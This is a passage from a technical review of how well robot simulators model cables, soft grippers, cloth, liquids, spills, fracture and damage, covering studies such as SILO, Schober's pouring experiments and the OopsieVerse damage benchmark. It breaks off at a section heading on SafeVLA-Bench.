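The second study, *SILO* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), successfully used a chain of rigid capsules to simulate a cable. The robot had to press the cable into one to three U-shaped clips on a board. The simulated cable had springs at its joints, and each spring's rest position shifted toward the current bend, so the cable stayed partly bent. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the settings didn't correspond to any measured material property. Without further training, the policy routed a real nylon rope through one clip in 24 of 24 attempts, through two in 22 and through three in 18.

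The same policy routed an Ethernet cable and a charger cable through three clips in 18 of 24 attempts each, and an HDMI cable in 14 of 24. Tao and colleagues suggest that the HDMI cable was too thick, but it measured 8.0 mm and the nylon rope 7.9 mm, so thickness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The HDMI cable's stiffness may have contributed, and the difference of four attempts could also be chance.

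The two tasks differ in at least three ways, most obviously in speed. The shape of a slow-moving cable depends mainly on its weight, its bending stiffness and whatever it touches. In a fast swing, inertia, damping and air resistance also matter, and an early error affects the rest of the motion.

Feedback may matter even more. In SILO, a camera measured the real cable's position at every step, and the policy reacted to it. Suppose a simulated cable moves 10% farther than the real one for the same gripper movement. Over a 20 cm move, the real cable would end up 2 cm short without feedback, but the error would stay around 1 mm if the policy used the camera to correct its course after every centimetre.

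An experiment by Tao and colleagues supports this. Their policy normally received the positions of four points on the cable just behind the gripper, and it succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts at a single clip from deliberately varied starting positions. A policy trained with two points succeeded in 11, and one trained with a single point in only 1. With one point, the robot had the cable's position but not its curve, and it almost always failed even though the crude cable model and slow movements were the same.

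Finally, routing depends less on how the material behaves than swinging does, because the robot holds the cable close to the clip and only has to insert the short piece next to the gripper. In the swinging task, the motion of the free tip depends on how the whole rope bends and stretches.

Neither study varied speed, feedback and material dependence separately, so they don't show how much each contributes. A useful experiment would let the robot track the rope during the swing and correct its motion, using the policy trained on the rigid chain. SILO can't currently do this because its robot stops between movements to synchronize with the simulation, which limits it to slow tasks.

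### A soft gripper seen by a camera

Soft grippers deform around an object, so a simulator has to predict the shape of the fingers as well as the object's motion. *PhyVisGen* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3D-printed rubbery fingers with finite elements and incremental potential contact, a method that prevents surfaces from intersecting. A real and a simulated robot performed the same movements with a beaker, a flask and a dish, while a wrist camera filmed the fingers.

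The team measured accuracy as the area where the two finger outlines overlap in the image, divided by the total area that either outline covers, so identical outlines give 100%. The average was 83% for the beaker and the flask and 85% for the dish. For a straight finger that appears 20 mm wide, a simulated finger with the right shape would give 83% if it were shifted sideways by just under 2 mm.

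In Isaac Sim, the overlap was only 39% to 56%, but the simulated gripper was rigid because Isaac Sim has no ready-made model of a soft gripper attached to a robot arm. The comparison shows that a simulated soft finger matches a real soft finger better than a simulated rigid finger does, but it doesn't show that the team's method is more accurate than other soft-body methods.

Zheng and colleagues also trained policies entirely on simulated data, and these succeeded in 13 to 19 of 20 attempts on the real robot, depending on the task. They didn't train any policies with a rigid simulated gripper for comparison, and they also worked hard to make the images realistic, so we can't tell how much the simulated softness contributed.

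### The same shape with different forces

A camera can't measure grip force or the stress inside a material. This matters for the glassware because a soft finger can have the right shape and still press much too hard. If a gripper closes to a fixed width around a rigid beaker, the positions of the gripper and the beaker determine how far the fingers must bend. Doubling the stiffness of the rubber throughout would double the force on the glass and the stress in the rubber, but the fingers' shape would be practically unchanged and the outlines would still overlap by 83%.

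The same applies to cloth. Suppose two grippers stretch a strip of fabric, 50 cm long and 10 cm wide, by 5 mm. At the typical stiffnesses Hu and colleagues list, the tension would be about 1 newton in woven cotton and 0.025 newtons in a knit. A simulator that used one fabric's stiffness for the other would get the force wrong by a factor of 40, with a Chamfer distance of practically zero. Before the strip goes taut, the simulated cloth can lie several centimetres from where it should and still pull on the grippers with nearly the right force, since it carries little more than its own weight.

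Adding a known load makes shape more informative. Chang and Padır (2020), in *Sim2Real2Sim*, did this for a cable that a robot had to unplug from one socket and plug into another. They modelled the cable as 15 rigid links. With guessed joint stiffnesses, the simulated cable sagged far too much or hardly at all, so they hung a 100-gram weight on the real cable and tracked printed markers along it. Because they knew the load, they could calculate the stiffness from the cable's final shape and the damping from its motion as it settled. They did this only for bending in one direction and left twisting for later work.

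Measuring force directly is better still. The assistive-care benchmark recorded both force and depth as a robot arm pressed into a medical manikin. If a simulated manikin were twice as stiff as the real one, comparing force and depth for a single push would reveal the error, even if the simulated surface had the right shape.

### Real cloth doesn't repeat itself

If a robot flings the same towel twice with the same commands, the towel doesn't take exactly the same path, because small differences in the initial wrinkles or the grip grow during the movement. In the 2023 benchmark, the cloth reached the table at slightly different times although the robots followed the same trajectory, so Blanco-Mulero and colleagues had to set the end of the free flight by hand for each recording. Hu and colleagues used a template to place each garment in the same outline, but could not reproduce its wrinkles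 in the simulation.

Some of the measured error therefore comes from variation between real repeats rather than from the simulator. Suppose the landing points of a marker on a towel differ by 3 cm (root mean square) between two repeats. The best single prediction is the average landing point, and its error is 3/√2, or about 2.1 cm. No deterministic simulator that starts from the same nominal state every time can do better. If a simulator's total error is 7 cm, this hardly matters, because removing the unavoidable part still leaves √(7² − 2.1²) = 6.7 cm. If its total error is 3 cm, only about 2.1 cm remains, and further tuning may just fit the random variation in one recording.

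Estimating the unavoidable error requires comparing repeats of the same movement with each other, using the same measure as for the simulator. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues compared different fabrics in this way but don't report the distances between repeats of the same fabric. Yang and colleagues' rope experiment gives some idea of how large the unavoidable error is. Over ten identical swings, the closest distance to the target had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4.7 cm for motions learned with the rod engine and 6.1 to 14.3 cm for those learned with the chain, so the unavoidable error depends on the motion as well as the rope.

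A few repeats are enough to estimate typical variation but not to find rare events. After the fling, the linen rag was partly folded, while the other two fabrics lay flatter. If a different cloth folded over in only one fling out of ten, there would be a 73% chance that none of three recordings showed the fold. A simulator that never produced the fold would then appear correct.

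## Liquids and spills

Unlike cloth, a liquid can break up into streams, drops and thin films, so a fixed mesh can't describe it. Most robot simulators that include liquid represent it as thousands of particles, and the size of the particles limits how small a spill the simulator can represent.

### Liquid as particles

In smoothed particle hydrodynamics (SPH), each particle carries a fixed mass of liquid, and the engine computes properties such as density by averaging over nearby particles. Schenck and Fox (2017), in *Reasoning About Liquids via Closed-Loop Simulation*, give the density at a point r as

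ρ(r) = Σ_j m_j·W(|r − r_j|, h),

where m_j and r_j are the mass and position of particle j, and W is a weight that falls to zero at the distance h. Where particles crowd together, the density rises above its normal value ρ₀, and a pressure of

p = c²·(ρ − ρ₀)

pushes them apart. Here c is the speed of sound in the liquid. A viscosity term slows particles that move past their neighbours, and a surface tension term pulls particles at the surface inward.

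Developers of particle-based liquid simulations often set the speed of sound far below its real value in water, about 1,480 metres per second, because with particles 2 mm apart the real value would require time steps of about a microsecond. The lower speed makes the simulated liquid easier to compress. If it is set to 10 metres per second, a column of water 10 cm tall sinks by about 0.5% under its own weight. A 200 mL glass of that height that should be full to the brim then has room for another 1 mL, so the simulation misses a spill of that size.

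Position-based fluids apply to liquids the method that position-based dynamics and XPBD use for cloth. The constraint at each particle is ρ/ρ₀ − 1 = 0, where ρ is the density and ρ₀ is the rest density. The engine shifts the particles in repeated passes until the density is close to ρ₀. This allows longer time steps, but if the passes stop too early, the liquid stays compressed. *FluidLab* (Xian, Zhu et al., 2023) notes that researchers don't consider position-based dynamics accurate enough for realistic interaction between solids and liquids. That is a serious weakness for simulating spills, which depend on how liquid moves against a container.

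FluidLab, a set of simulated tasks with liquids, instead uses the material point method, which also handles dough and soil. To make the material flow, the engine resets most of each particle's recorded deformation at every step, so the liquid still resists compression but doesn't spring back to an earlier shape. The engine can't separate two drops in the same grid cell.

A developer whose engine can't simulate liquids can pour small rigid balls instead. In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) simulated 6,000 pours of marbles with the engine ODE to study what causes spills. The marbles weren't meant to represent water, and balls of that size would be a coarse substitute for it. Each is 1.5 cm wide and has a volume of about 1.8 mL, or roughly 35 drops of water.

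Smaller balls would still behave differently from water. Friction lets them form a heap, so a cup filled to the brim with balls may lose none at a tilt of 10 degrees, whereas water would spill. Balls can also jam in a narrow neck or bounce off a rim. They are adequate for testing how the weight of the contents affects the arm, or for estimating where a stream will land.

### What decides a spill

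| Kind of spill | What mainly decides it | What the simulation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | Amount poured and size of the container | Correct volume |
| Stream that misses the opening | Speed and direction of the liquid at the lip | Particles much smaller than the opening |
| Sloshing over the rim | Container shape, fill level and acceleration | A surface that moves freely |
| Dribble down the outside | Flow speed, surface tension, wetting and the sharpness of the rim | A wetting model and very fine detail |

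Wetting, the tendency of a liquid to spread on a surface, often makes water cling to the rim of a glass and run down the outside when someone pours slowly. Viscosity strongly affects how honey flows, but for water in a mug it mainly affects how long sloshing continues.

Suppose one particle stands for 0.1 mL of water, or about two drops. A spill of ten drops is then five particles, and a small error in the path of one of them changes the spilled volume by 20%. Schenck and Fox's pipe experiment was at least this coarse, with no more than 8,000 particles for one litre of water.

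A dribble is harder still to simulate. One that is 1 cm wide, 10 cm long and 0.3 mm thick contains 0.3 mL, or three particles. Each particle represents a 4.6 mm cube of liquid, so the three form separate lumps on the glass instead of a film. Particles spaced 0.3 mm apart could form a film one particle thick, but a 75 cl bottle of wine would need nearly 28 million of them.

Particle size also affects how a benchmark scores spills. ManiSkill2, for example, counts a pour as successful if fewer than 100 particles end up outside the container. A robot could therefore spill almost 10 mL and pass if each particle represents 0.1 mL, but less than 0.8 mL if each represents 0.008 mL. A limit in millilitres would allow the same volume of spill at any particle size.

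### Simulated and real pours

Schenck and Fox compared simulated water with real water in 12 pours from a cup or a bottle. They heated the real water so that a thermal camera could pick it out, and fitted the simulated liquid's parameters to the recordings. They then measured how well the two matched in camera images, using the same overlap score as the soft-gripper study.

The average overlap was 66%. It was about 78% when the container started 60% or 90% full, but only 36% when it started 30% full. The simulation was least accurate for small amounts of liquid, which is a bad sign for simulating spills. Continuously pulling the particles toward the water in the camera image raised the average to 78%. This can help a robot track a pour in progress, but it can't be used to test a pour in advance, because there is no real pour to correct against yet.

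In *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting*, Schober, Güldenring and colleagues (2024) compared volumes rather than image overlap, which doesn't measure how much liquid spills. Their robot had to pour liquid into cell culture flasks, which have narrow openings. They simulated 6,805 pours in Flex, the position-based engine from the 2023 cloth benchmark, varying the container, the starting volume, the final tilt and the time at which the pour stopped. A real UR5e arm then performed 50 of the simulated pours from a cell culture flask.

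| Spilled volume | Pours | Mean difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real spill smaller than simulated | 35 | 2.1 mL | 13.2 mL |
| Real spill larger than simulated | 15 | 0.5 mL | 2.4 mL |

The simulator overestimated the spill by about 1.3 mL on average, which is more than the average real spill (less than 1 mL). Schober and colleagues report neither the particle size nor how they matched the simulated liquid to the real one, so we can't tell whether finer particles would have reduced the error.

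The volume that reached the receiving flask was less accurate, with a root mean square error of 10.8 mL and a maximum error of 49.3 mL. For pours from a larger media bottle, the root mean square error was 29.2 mL. Errors this large can cause spills when the receiving container has little room left.

### Errors on the dangerous side

If a simulator predicts a 5 mL spill and the real robot spills 1 mL, the developer may reject a safe movement or spend time improving it. If the simulator predicts no spill and the robot spills 2 mL next to an open power supply, a dangerous movement has passed the test. Even an average error of zero would not rule out such failures, because overestimates in some pours can cancel underestimates in others.

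A developer could add a safety margin to each predicted spill. Adding 2.4 mL would have covered every underestimate in the 50 pours. Even for later pours of the same kind, that sample is only large enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the underestimate would exceed the margin in no more than about 6% of them. A different flask or liquid would require new measurements.

The 35 overestimates are less reassuring than they seem, because developers don't choose pours at random. For each task, Schober and colleagues looked for the simulated pour with the lowest sum of the error in the starting volume, the error in the volume received and the spilled volume. For a cell culture flask and a target below 105 mL, they could always find a simulated pour with no spill. Since a real spill is never less than zero, any error in the simulated spill for such a pour must be an underestimate, which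 is the dangerous kind.

### Wine pouring in Gym-Anything for Robotics

In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had AI agents write robot simulations, including one in which two arms pour wine. One agent researched the task and built the simulation. Over three rounds, four others inspected the code, reran experiments and reported faults for the first agent to correct. All five were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

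The wine consists of SPH particles 2 mm in size, and a 75 cl bottle holds 93,750 of them. Each stands for 0.008 mL, so a drop is about six particles. The simulation models how wine wets glass, where it separates from the lip, and how air trapped in the bottle makes it glug, which causes the stream to pulse. The simulated bottle empties at the rate measured for a real wine bottle in a 2012 Cambridge study.

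In one task, the robot has to pour 135 to 165 mL of wine into a glass without spilling or leaving drips on the bottle. The checker measures the spill and the drips in millilitres. The agents also ran 12 checks of the physics, including the liquid's load on its container, the sloshing frequency, the force needed to tip the glass and the point at which the wine starts to flow. A simulation could pass these four checks and still have the wrong amount of wine run down the outside of the bottle. The 0.3 mL dribble from the earlier example would be about 37 particles, which in a layer one particle deep would cover 1.5 square centimetres instead of 10.

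A dishwashing simulation in the same collection avoids this limit by storing the depth of the water at each point on a surface. Its cells are 2 to 10 mm wide, but the film in a cell can be much thinner. The agents checked the simulated drainage of the film against a standard formula.

The inspections also found errors that would have made a spill count wrong. In a cooking simulation, most of the sauce in a tilted pan leaked through the steel wall before it could reach the rim. In another test, sauce stayed floating at counter height after the robot lowered the bowl past the counter's edge. The agent that built the simulation fixed both errors.

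Aggarwal and Welleck compare their simulations with earlier general benchmarks (SoftGym and ManiSkill2), laboratory simulations (LabUtopia and AutoBio) and household simulations (iGibson 2.0 and RoboCasa365).

| Simulator | Liquid | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| SoftGym | Position-based fluid | Fraction poured |
| ManiSkill2 | Material point method | Level within 4 mm; fewer than 100 particles spilled |
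| LabUtopia | Position-based fluid | Tilt angle past a threshold |
| AutoBio | Flat surface that swings like a pendulum | Position of the pipette tip relative to the surface |
| iGibson 2.0 | Droplets from a tap | Whether an object has absorbed a droplet |
| RoboCasa365 | Region below the tap that counts as water | Object inside the region |
| Gym-Anything wine pouring | SPH with wetting and trapped air | Volumes poured and spilled, in mL |

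According to Aggarwal and Welleck, the earlier liquid simulations they examined came with no reported quantitative check of the physics. Aggarwal and Welleck's own checks are an advance, but AI agents both designed and ran them, and some compare the simulation with theory or expected behaviour instead of measurements. The detail also takes computing time, and a simulation can pass the inspections while running up to 200 times slower than real time. At that speed, a 20-second pour would take over an hour to simulate.

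### Tilt as a substitute for liquid

A checker can infer a spill from the container's movement without simulating any liquid. The simplest rule is to count a spill when the container tilts past a fixed angle. LabUtopia does simulate the liquid, but it uses a similar rule to decide whether a pour has succeeded.

For a slowly tilting cylindrical mug that is at least half full, the liquid reaches the rim at an angle θ given by

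tan θ = (H − h)/R,

where H is the height of the mug, h the depth of the liquid and R the inner radius. In a mug 10 cm tall with a radius of 4 cm, coffee 9 cm deep reaches the rim at 14 degrees, and coffee 6 cm deep at 45 degrees. A checker with a fixed threshold of 45 degrees would therefore miss every spill from the fuller mug between 14 and 45 degrees. The threshold has to depend on how full the mug is.

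Acceleration can spill coffee from an upright mug. If the mug accelerates sideways at a steady rate a, the coffee's surface tilts by arctan(a/g). At 2 metres per second squared, this is 11.5 degrees, which leaves the fuller mug a margin of only 2.5 degrees. If the acceleration starts suddenly, the coffee can swing to nearly twice its steady tilt and may spill.

Repeated small movements can have the same effect if they match the frequency at which the coffee sloshes:

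f = (1/2π)·√((1.84·g/R)·tanh(1.84·h/R)).

For this mug, f is about 3.4 swings per second. If the arm vibrates at that rate, the sloshing grows with each swing. A pendulum 2.2 cm long has the same frequency, so a pendulum model like AutoBio's can reproduce the timing of the sloshing with very little computation. But the model keeps the surface flat and the volume constant, so no liquid leaves the container, and the developer has to infer a spill from the surface crossing the rim.

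A tilt rule is adequate if the robot moves an open container slowly and smoothly, its shape and fill level are known, and any liquid over the rim counts as a failure. Under these conditions, the rule tends to predict a spill slightly early because surface tension lets water bulge a little above the rim before it runs over. For faster movements, the rule needs to include acceleration and sloshing, and the developer should check the threshold with a real mug.

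A rule based on tilt angle can't detect a spill when a robot overfills an upright glass. The angle also doesn't show how much coffee has left a mug, or whether it landed on a tray or got into a laptop. A test that scores liquid damage has to simulate where the liquid goes.

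## Fracture and breakage

In a standard rigid-body engine, a glass that falls off a table bounces, slides and comes to rest. No force can break it, because its shape is fixed. To simulate breakage, a developer has to add a model of whether the glass breaks, where it cracks and where the pieces go.

### Pieces cut in advance

The method that takes the least computation is to cut the object into pieces before the simulation starts. The engine treats the object as one rigid body until a contact force exceeds a threshold, then replaces it with the pieces. Developers often choose the pieces by scattering random points through the object and making one piece from the region nearest each point. *Breaking Bad* (Sellán, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that this produces only convex pieces, which look artificially regular.

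Replacing an object with broken pieces once the contact force passes a threshold takes almost no extra computing time until the object breaks, but the threshold is unreliable. With hard contact, the calculated force depends on the timestep, so the same fall may break a mug with short steps but not with long ones. A single threshold also doesn't account for where the blow lands, although a knock that the mug's base survives may snap off its handle. If the new pieces overlap, the engine pushes them apart and may throw them across the room.

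Joining an object's pieces with bonds allows part of it to break off. Hollis, Fan and Yang (2026) used this method in *SceneAgent*, a system that turns scans into simulated scenes, to model ceramic jars that fall or that a robot hand pushes off a pedestal. They divided each jar's surface into patches 4.5 mm thick and joined them with bonds in NVIDIA Blast, a library for simulating destruction. A bond breaks permanently when the stress in the jar's wall exceeds the material's strength.

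The cracks can only follow the boundaries between patches, so the patches determine the shape of the shards. The wall thickness is also an estimate. For the same bending load, stress is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, so if the real wall were 3 mm thick, the stress would be 2.25 times the calculated value. The scene file format that SceneAgent exports doesn't cover fracture, so a user who moves a jar to another engine has to set up its breakage again.

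### Cracks between elements

Cohesive models start from a finite element mesh and let neighbouring elements separate. The connection between two elements resists opening until the stress across it reaches the material's tensile strength σ, then weakens until it breaks. The fracture energy G is the work needed to open one square metre of crack. The user has to supply σ, G and the stiffness E.

For their jars, Hollis and colleagues assume a stiffness E of 6 gigapascals, a strength σ of 6 megapascals and a fracture energy G of 14 joules per square metre. In a cohesive model with these values, the partly broken zone at the tip of a crack is roughly EG/σ² = 2.3 mm long. The mesh needs several elements within this length, so each element should be smaller than a millimetre. Sound crosses a half-millimetre element of this ceramic in about 0.28 microseconds, and the usual update scheme becomes unstable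 if its time steps are longer than that. An ordinary 2-millisecond physics step must therefore be split into more than 7,000 steps.

The mesh also restricts the path of the crack. On a grid of squares, a diagonal crack has to follow a staircase that is 41% longer than the straight line, however small the squares are, and takes 41% more energy to open.

Hollis and colleagues used a cohesive model for a sheet of parchment that two simulated robot hands tore from a roll and laid over a bowl. During the tear, 49 connections failed one after another, and the detached sheet covered 95% of the opening. The strength, fracture energy and friction were engineering estimates, and they leave validation against measured breaking forces to future work. The demonstration shows that a sheet can tear during a simulated task, but not that the same pull would tear real parchment.

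### Phase fields and peridynamics

A phase-field model lets cracks cross the mesh freely by giving each point a damage value d, from 0 for intact material to 1 for fully cracked. *Mastering Multi-State Dynamics* (Feng and Luan, 2026) uses such a model to simulate robotic cutting. In this model, d never decreases. The model multiplies the material's resistance to stretching and shearing by (1 − d)² but leaves its resistance to compression unchanged, because the two sides of a crack can still press on each other.

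In this model, a crack starts when the stretching energy stored per unit volume reaches about G/(2ℓ), where ℓ is the width of the band over which the model spreads the crack. Since this energy grows with the square of the stress, the breaking stress is proportional to √(EG/ℓ). The band must be several grid cells wide. If a developer makes it four times wider to suit a coarse grid, the simulated material becomes half as strong.

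The engine must also solve a system of equations for the damage. Feng and Luan do this only in a box around the knife, but a simulation step still takes about ten times as long as in a comparable rigid-body simulation. Damage can't grow outside the box, so a brittle slab can't snap at its far end when the knife presses on it. Their simulated peanut brittle has a stiffness of only 1 megapascal, about that of soft rubber, so the cutting forces may differ greatly from those for real candy.

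Peridynamics represents a material as particles with bonds to all neighbours within a distance δ, called the horizon. In the simplest version, a bond breaks permanently when it stretches by more than

s = √(5G/(9Kδ)),

where K is the material's resistance to uniform compression. This formula gives a crack the correct energy whatever the horizon. With the values for the ceramic jars, a Poisson's ratio of 0.25 and a horizon of 3 mm, bonds break at a stretch of 0.08%.

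In peridynamics, cracks can branch without following a mesh, but the calculation is large. At a spacing of 1 mm, a 0.3 kg mug has about 160,000 particles and 10 million bonds. Particles near a surface also have too few neighbours, which makes the material there too soft unless the developer corrects for it. If particles bond with neighbours up to 3 mm away, this affects every particle in a 4.5 mm wall, because all of them are within 3 mm of a surface.

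### Cuts that close again

The material point method can model fracture with a phase field, as in Feng and Luan's simulator, or with a simpler damage rule. The method can separate stretched material too early. It can also fail to fully separate the two sides of a cut, because particles on both sides can still exchange momentum through the same grid points.

*BladeMaster* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated robot that cut a slice, withdrew the knife and lifted the slice from below. Without special treatment, the surrounding material rose with the slice. BladeMaster prevents this by permanently recording which side of the blade each particle was on. It ran faster than real time in examples with up to about 9,000 particles. However, it separates material only where a blade has passed, so it can't simulate a dropped object cracking. *TopoCut* (2025), which describes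 another cutting simulator, says the material point method can't fully support dexterous cutting because of its fragility and limited resolution.

### Measured knife forces

Cutting is the only kind of breakage covered here for which researchers have compared simulated forces with measurements. *DiSECt* (Heiden, Macklin and colleagues, 2022) joins the two sides of a planned cut with springs that weaken in proportion to the force of the knife. The user has to specify the whole cut surface beforehand. One second of cutting takes about 30 seconds to compute, compared with over 32 hours for an average run of the commercial simulator used as a reference.

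They fitted the springs to recordings from a force sensor mounted between a robot and its knife. The average error was 0.25 newtons for an apple and 0.38 for a potato, but on the same cuts they used for fitting. In another test, they fitted the model to the first 0.4 seconds of a cut and simulated 0.9 seconds. With separate settings for each spring, the error rose from 0.31 to 5.9 newtons, because the knife hadn't yet reached the lower springs during the fitted part. With the same settings for all springs, it rose from 0.38 to 4.8 newtons.

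The fitted simulator was still useful for planning. Heiden and colleagues used DiSECt to optimize slicing motions, which reduced the average knife force on a real robot by more than 40% compared with cutting straight down.

Yang and colleagues compared a cut simulated in BladeMaster with a single real cut through a banana, estimating the real force from the robot's joint torques. The simulated force was similar in size until the knife reached the support underneath, but it fluctuated more. Averaging 20 runs with different particle positions brought the simulated force closer to the measurement, as did using 64 times as many particles, so the force in any one run depends partly on how the simulator divides the banana into particles.

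These cutting comparisons provide little evidence of how well simulators model accidental breakage. The knife determines where the material separates, so the simulator doesn't have to predict where a crack will start. In a dropped mug, that depends on the stress and the flaws in the ceramic.

### Whether a mug breaks

Even a simulator with perfect mechanics couldn't predict the breaking load of a particular mug without information about its flaws. In 1921, the engineer A. A. Griffith showed that a crack grows when the elastic energy it releases is enough to create the new surfaces. For a crack of length 2a through a wide plate, the strength is

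σ = √(EG/(πa)).

With the values that Hollis and colleagues assume, a strength of 6 megapascals corresponds to a = 0.74 mm, or a crack about 1.5 mm long. A mug with a crack four times as long breaks at 3 megapascals, so two mugs that look identical can break at very different loads.

A breakage model should therefore return a probability. Engineers commonly use the Weibull distribution,

P = 1 − exp(−(σ/σ₀)^m),

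where σ₀ is the stress at which 63% of samples break, and a higher m means that their strengths are more alike. The table uses σ₀ = 6 megapascals and m = 10, a plausible value for ceramics.

| Stress in the mug | Mugs that break | Prediction with a fixed strength of 6 MPa |
|---|---|---|
| 4 MPa | 1.7% | None |
| 5 MPa | 15% | None |
| 5.5 MPa | 34% | None |
| 7 MPa | 99% | All |

At 5 megapascals, a test with a fixed strength would miss all 15 breaks in 100 drops. The table also shows that if the real stress is 5.5 megapascals and the simulator calculates 5, the predicted breaking probability is less than half the real one. Errors in simulated peak forces can be far larger than this 10% or so.

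To estimate σ₀ and m, a developer has to break a batch of real mugs. Larger objects need a lower σ₀ because they are more likely to contain a severe flaw. With m = 10, doubling the volume under stress lowers σ₀ by about 7%.

Neither SceneAgent nor Breaking Bad provides evidence on whether a real object would break. Breaking Bad is a dataset of more than a million simulated breaks of about 10,000 objects. Sellán and colleagues scaled all the objects to the same size, varied the breaking threshold at random and discarded any result with fewer than two pieces. The dataset therefore contains no intact objects and can't show which impacts a mug survives.

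### Where the cracks run

To create the Breaking Bad dataset, Sellán and colleagues calculated the ways each shape most naturally breaks and combined them to match a simulated impact. After this preparation, each new break took about a millisecond to compute, whereas detailed physical simulations of fracture often take days or weeks.

According to the paper, the method covers only brittle fracture, so it isn't suitable for metal that bends before it breaks. Cracks appear instantly instead of spreading, they follow the faces of the mesh, and each object consists of a single material.

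*GARF* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network on these simulated fragments to reassemble broken objects. The network correctly placed 95% of simulated fragments of everyday objects and 91% of fragments scanned from real ones. The real objects had only two pieces each, which makes them easier to reassemble. The network did poorly on stone tools, whose flakes even experts find hard to match.

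The result suggests that simulated crack surfaces resemble real ones closely enough to train a network for reassembly. It doesn't show that a simulated mug cracks in the same place as a real one after the same impact. Testing that would require recording the impact and comparing simulated and real crack patterns over many breaks, since hidden flaws also affect a crack's path.

### Where the pieces go

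An engine can simulate the shards of a broken object as ordinary rigid bodies, but it needs the right starting speeds. A 0.3 kg mug that falls half a metre has about 1.5 joules of energy. Opening one metre of cracks through a 4.5 mm wall takes only about 0.06 joules at the fracture energy assumed for the jars. Most of the energy therefore remains for motion, vibration and heat, and how far the shards fly depends on how the simulator divides it. The shards also bounce, and the engines in the cube-toss study reproduced bouncing badly.

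There is limited evidence on how accurately simulators predict the motion of pieces after an object is cut or broken. Yang and colleagues' simulated banana pieces moved much like the real ones when the knife pushed them aside, but they compared the motion by eye, and slowly pushed fruit is easier to predict than flying shards.

In SceneAgent, AI agents reconstructed a simulation from a video of a watermelon breaking on impact. Across this and two other videos, the simulated motion overlapped the original by 99% on average with one of the AI models. The videos were synthetic, and the agents adjusted the simulation until it matched them. Hollis and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters might fit equally well and that they haven't tested the fitted ones on other interactions. The agents therefore reproduced a known break, which is much easier than predicting where the pieces of a new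 one will land.

### Dents, bending and wear

A tin can dropped in a rigid-body engine also doesn't dent. Finite elements and the material point method can simulate permanent deformation with a plasticity model, in which material stressed beyond its yield stress doesn't fully return to its original shape. BladeMaster's banana, for example, yields at 30 kilopascals. A developer can model a metal rod as a chain of rigid links and shift a joint's rest angle when its torque exceeds a limit.

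Wear is usually too slow to simulate particle by particle. A common approximation, Archard's law, gives the volume worn away as

V = k·F·s/H,

where F is the pressing force, s the sliding distance and H the hardness of the softer surface. The coefficient k can differ by orders of magnitude between materials and with lubrication, so the developer has to measure it for the surfaces in question.

Repeated knocks can also lengthen a crack in a mug without visibly changing the mug. If each simulated episode starts with a new mug, the test can't show whether the hundredth gentle knock would break a mug.

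## Damage scores and force limits in safety benchmarks

Current safety benchmarks generally leave simulated objects whole and assess damage by applying simple rules to values that the physics engine already computes, such as contact forces, positions and temperatures. A mug can therefore count as broken without cracking. This takes almost no extra computing time, but the results depend on how accurate the values are and how suitable the limits are.

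### Health points in OopsieVerse

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents DamageSim, a plug-in that gives the robot and every tracked object a health value from 100 (undamaged) to 0 (destroyed). It works with two household simulators, OmniGibson, which runs on NVIDIA's Omniverse platform, and RoboCasa, which runs on MuJoCo. Each rigid part has its own health, and an object's health equals that of its most damaged part. Health never recovers. Losing health doesn't change how an object moves, so a wineglass with no health left can still stand on a shelf.

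In each physics step, DamageSim reads the contact forces on a part and splits each one into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it. It then adds up the sizes of the components to get F∥ and F⊥. When a falling glass lands, the force that stops it counts toward F∥. When two fingers squeeze a glass while lifting it, their pressure counts toward F⊥. The load and the damage for that step are

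load = α·F∥ + β·F⊥,

damage = Λ·max(load − E, 0).

E is the load that the part can bear, and Λ is the number of health points it loses for each newton above that.

Heat and liquid damage work the same way. An object loses points for every degree outside its safe temperature range and for every liquid particle that touches it beyond a tolerated number. A laptop tolerates 20 particles, but like the spill limits in other benchmarks, this number means little without the particle size. Only OmniGibson simulates temperature and liquid, so DamageSim can't calculate either kind of damage in RoboCasa.

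Balaji and colleagues set the limits by hand for each object:

| Object | Tolerated load (E) | Points lost per newton above it (Λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 15 N | 100 |
| Wine bottle | 50 N | 100 |
| Plate | 50 N | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 150 N | 1 |
| Robot | 70 N | 0.2 |

The paper describes the values as a proxy for unsafe contact and advises users to start from the values for a similar object and adjust them. It doesn't report breaking any real objects to find the limits. The simulated wineglass goes from intact to destroyed between 15 and 16 newtons, so its breaking force is nearly fixed, whereas real glasses vary in strength.

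### What OopsieVerse found

The benchmark has 32 tasks, including some that are the same in both simulators. The robot can complete most of them with either a quick but damaging method or a more careful one. For example, it has to put a cereal box on a shelf among bottles and a wineglass, pour water next to a laptop, or add a log to a burning fire.

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, an NVIDIA policy that chooses actions from camera images and a written instruction, on eight tasks. These are six of them:

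| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door (OmniGibson) | 92% | 4% |
| Ignite wood (OmniGibson) | 60% | 0% |
| Open a single door (RoboCasa) | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave (RoboCasa) | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove (RoboCasa) | 88% | 8% |
| Put an item in a microwave (RoboCasa) | 20% | 20% |

The paper reports 30 episodes per task, but all the percentages are multiples of four, which fits 25 episodes better. The gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance in most of these tasks. It shows that GR00T often exceeded the chosen limits, but not that a real microwave or robot would have been damaged in 88% of attempts.

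Health scores can also help train a policy. When Balaji and colleagues rewarded a policy only for getting a plate to its target, it learned to drop the plate because that was fastest. Adding a penalty for lost health raised the share of safe completions from almost 0% to over 80%.

They then tested two policies on a real Franka arm. Each policy made 10 attempts at shelving the cereal box and 10 at pouring water. One had learned from demonstrations by people who couldn't see the health values. The other had learned from a larger set of demonstrations that excluded episodes in which any object's health fell below 95. The first behaved unsafely in 15 of its 20 attempts and the second in 3. This is good evidence that a robot can learn from the scores to keep away from fragile things. It doesn't validate the force limits, because the researchers judged safety by visible events, such as a toppled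 bottle or water on a laptop, and didn't measure forces.

### Fixed limits in SafeVLA-Bench

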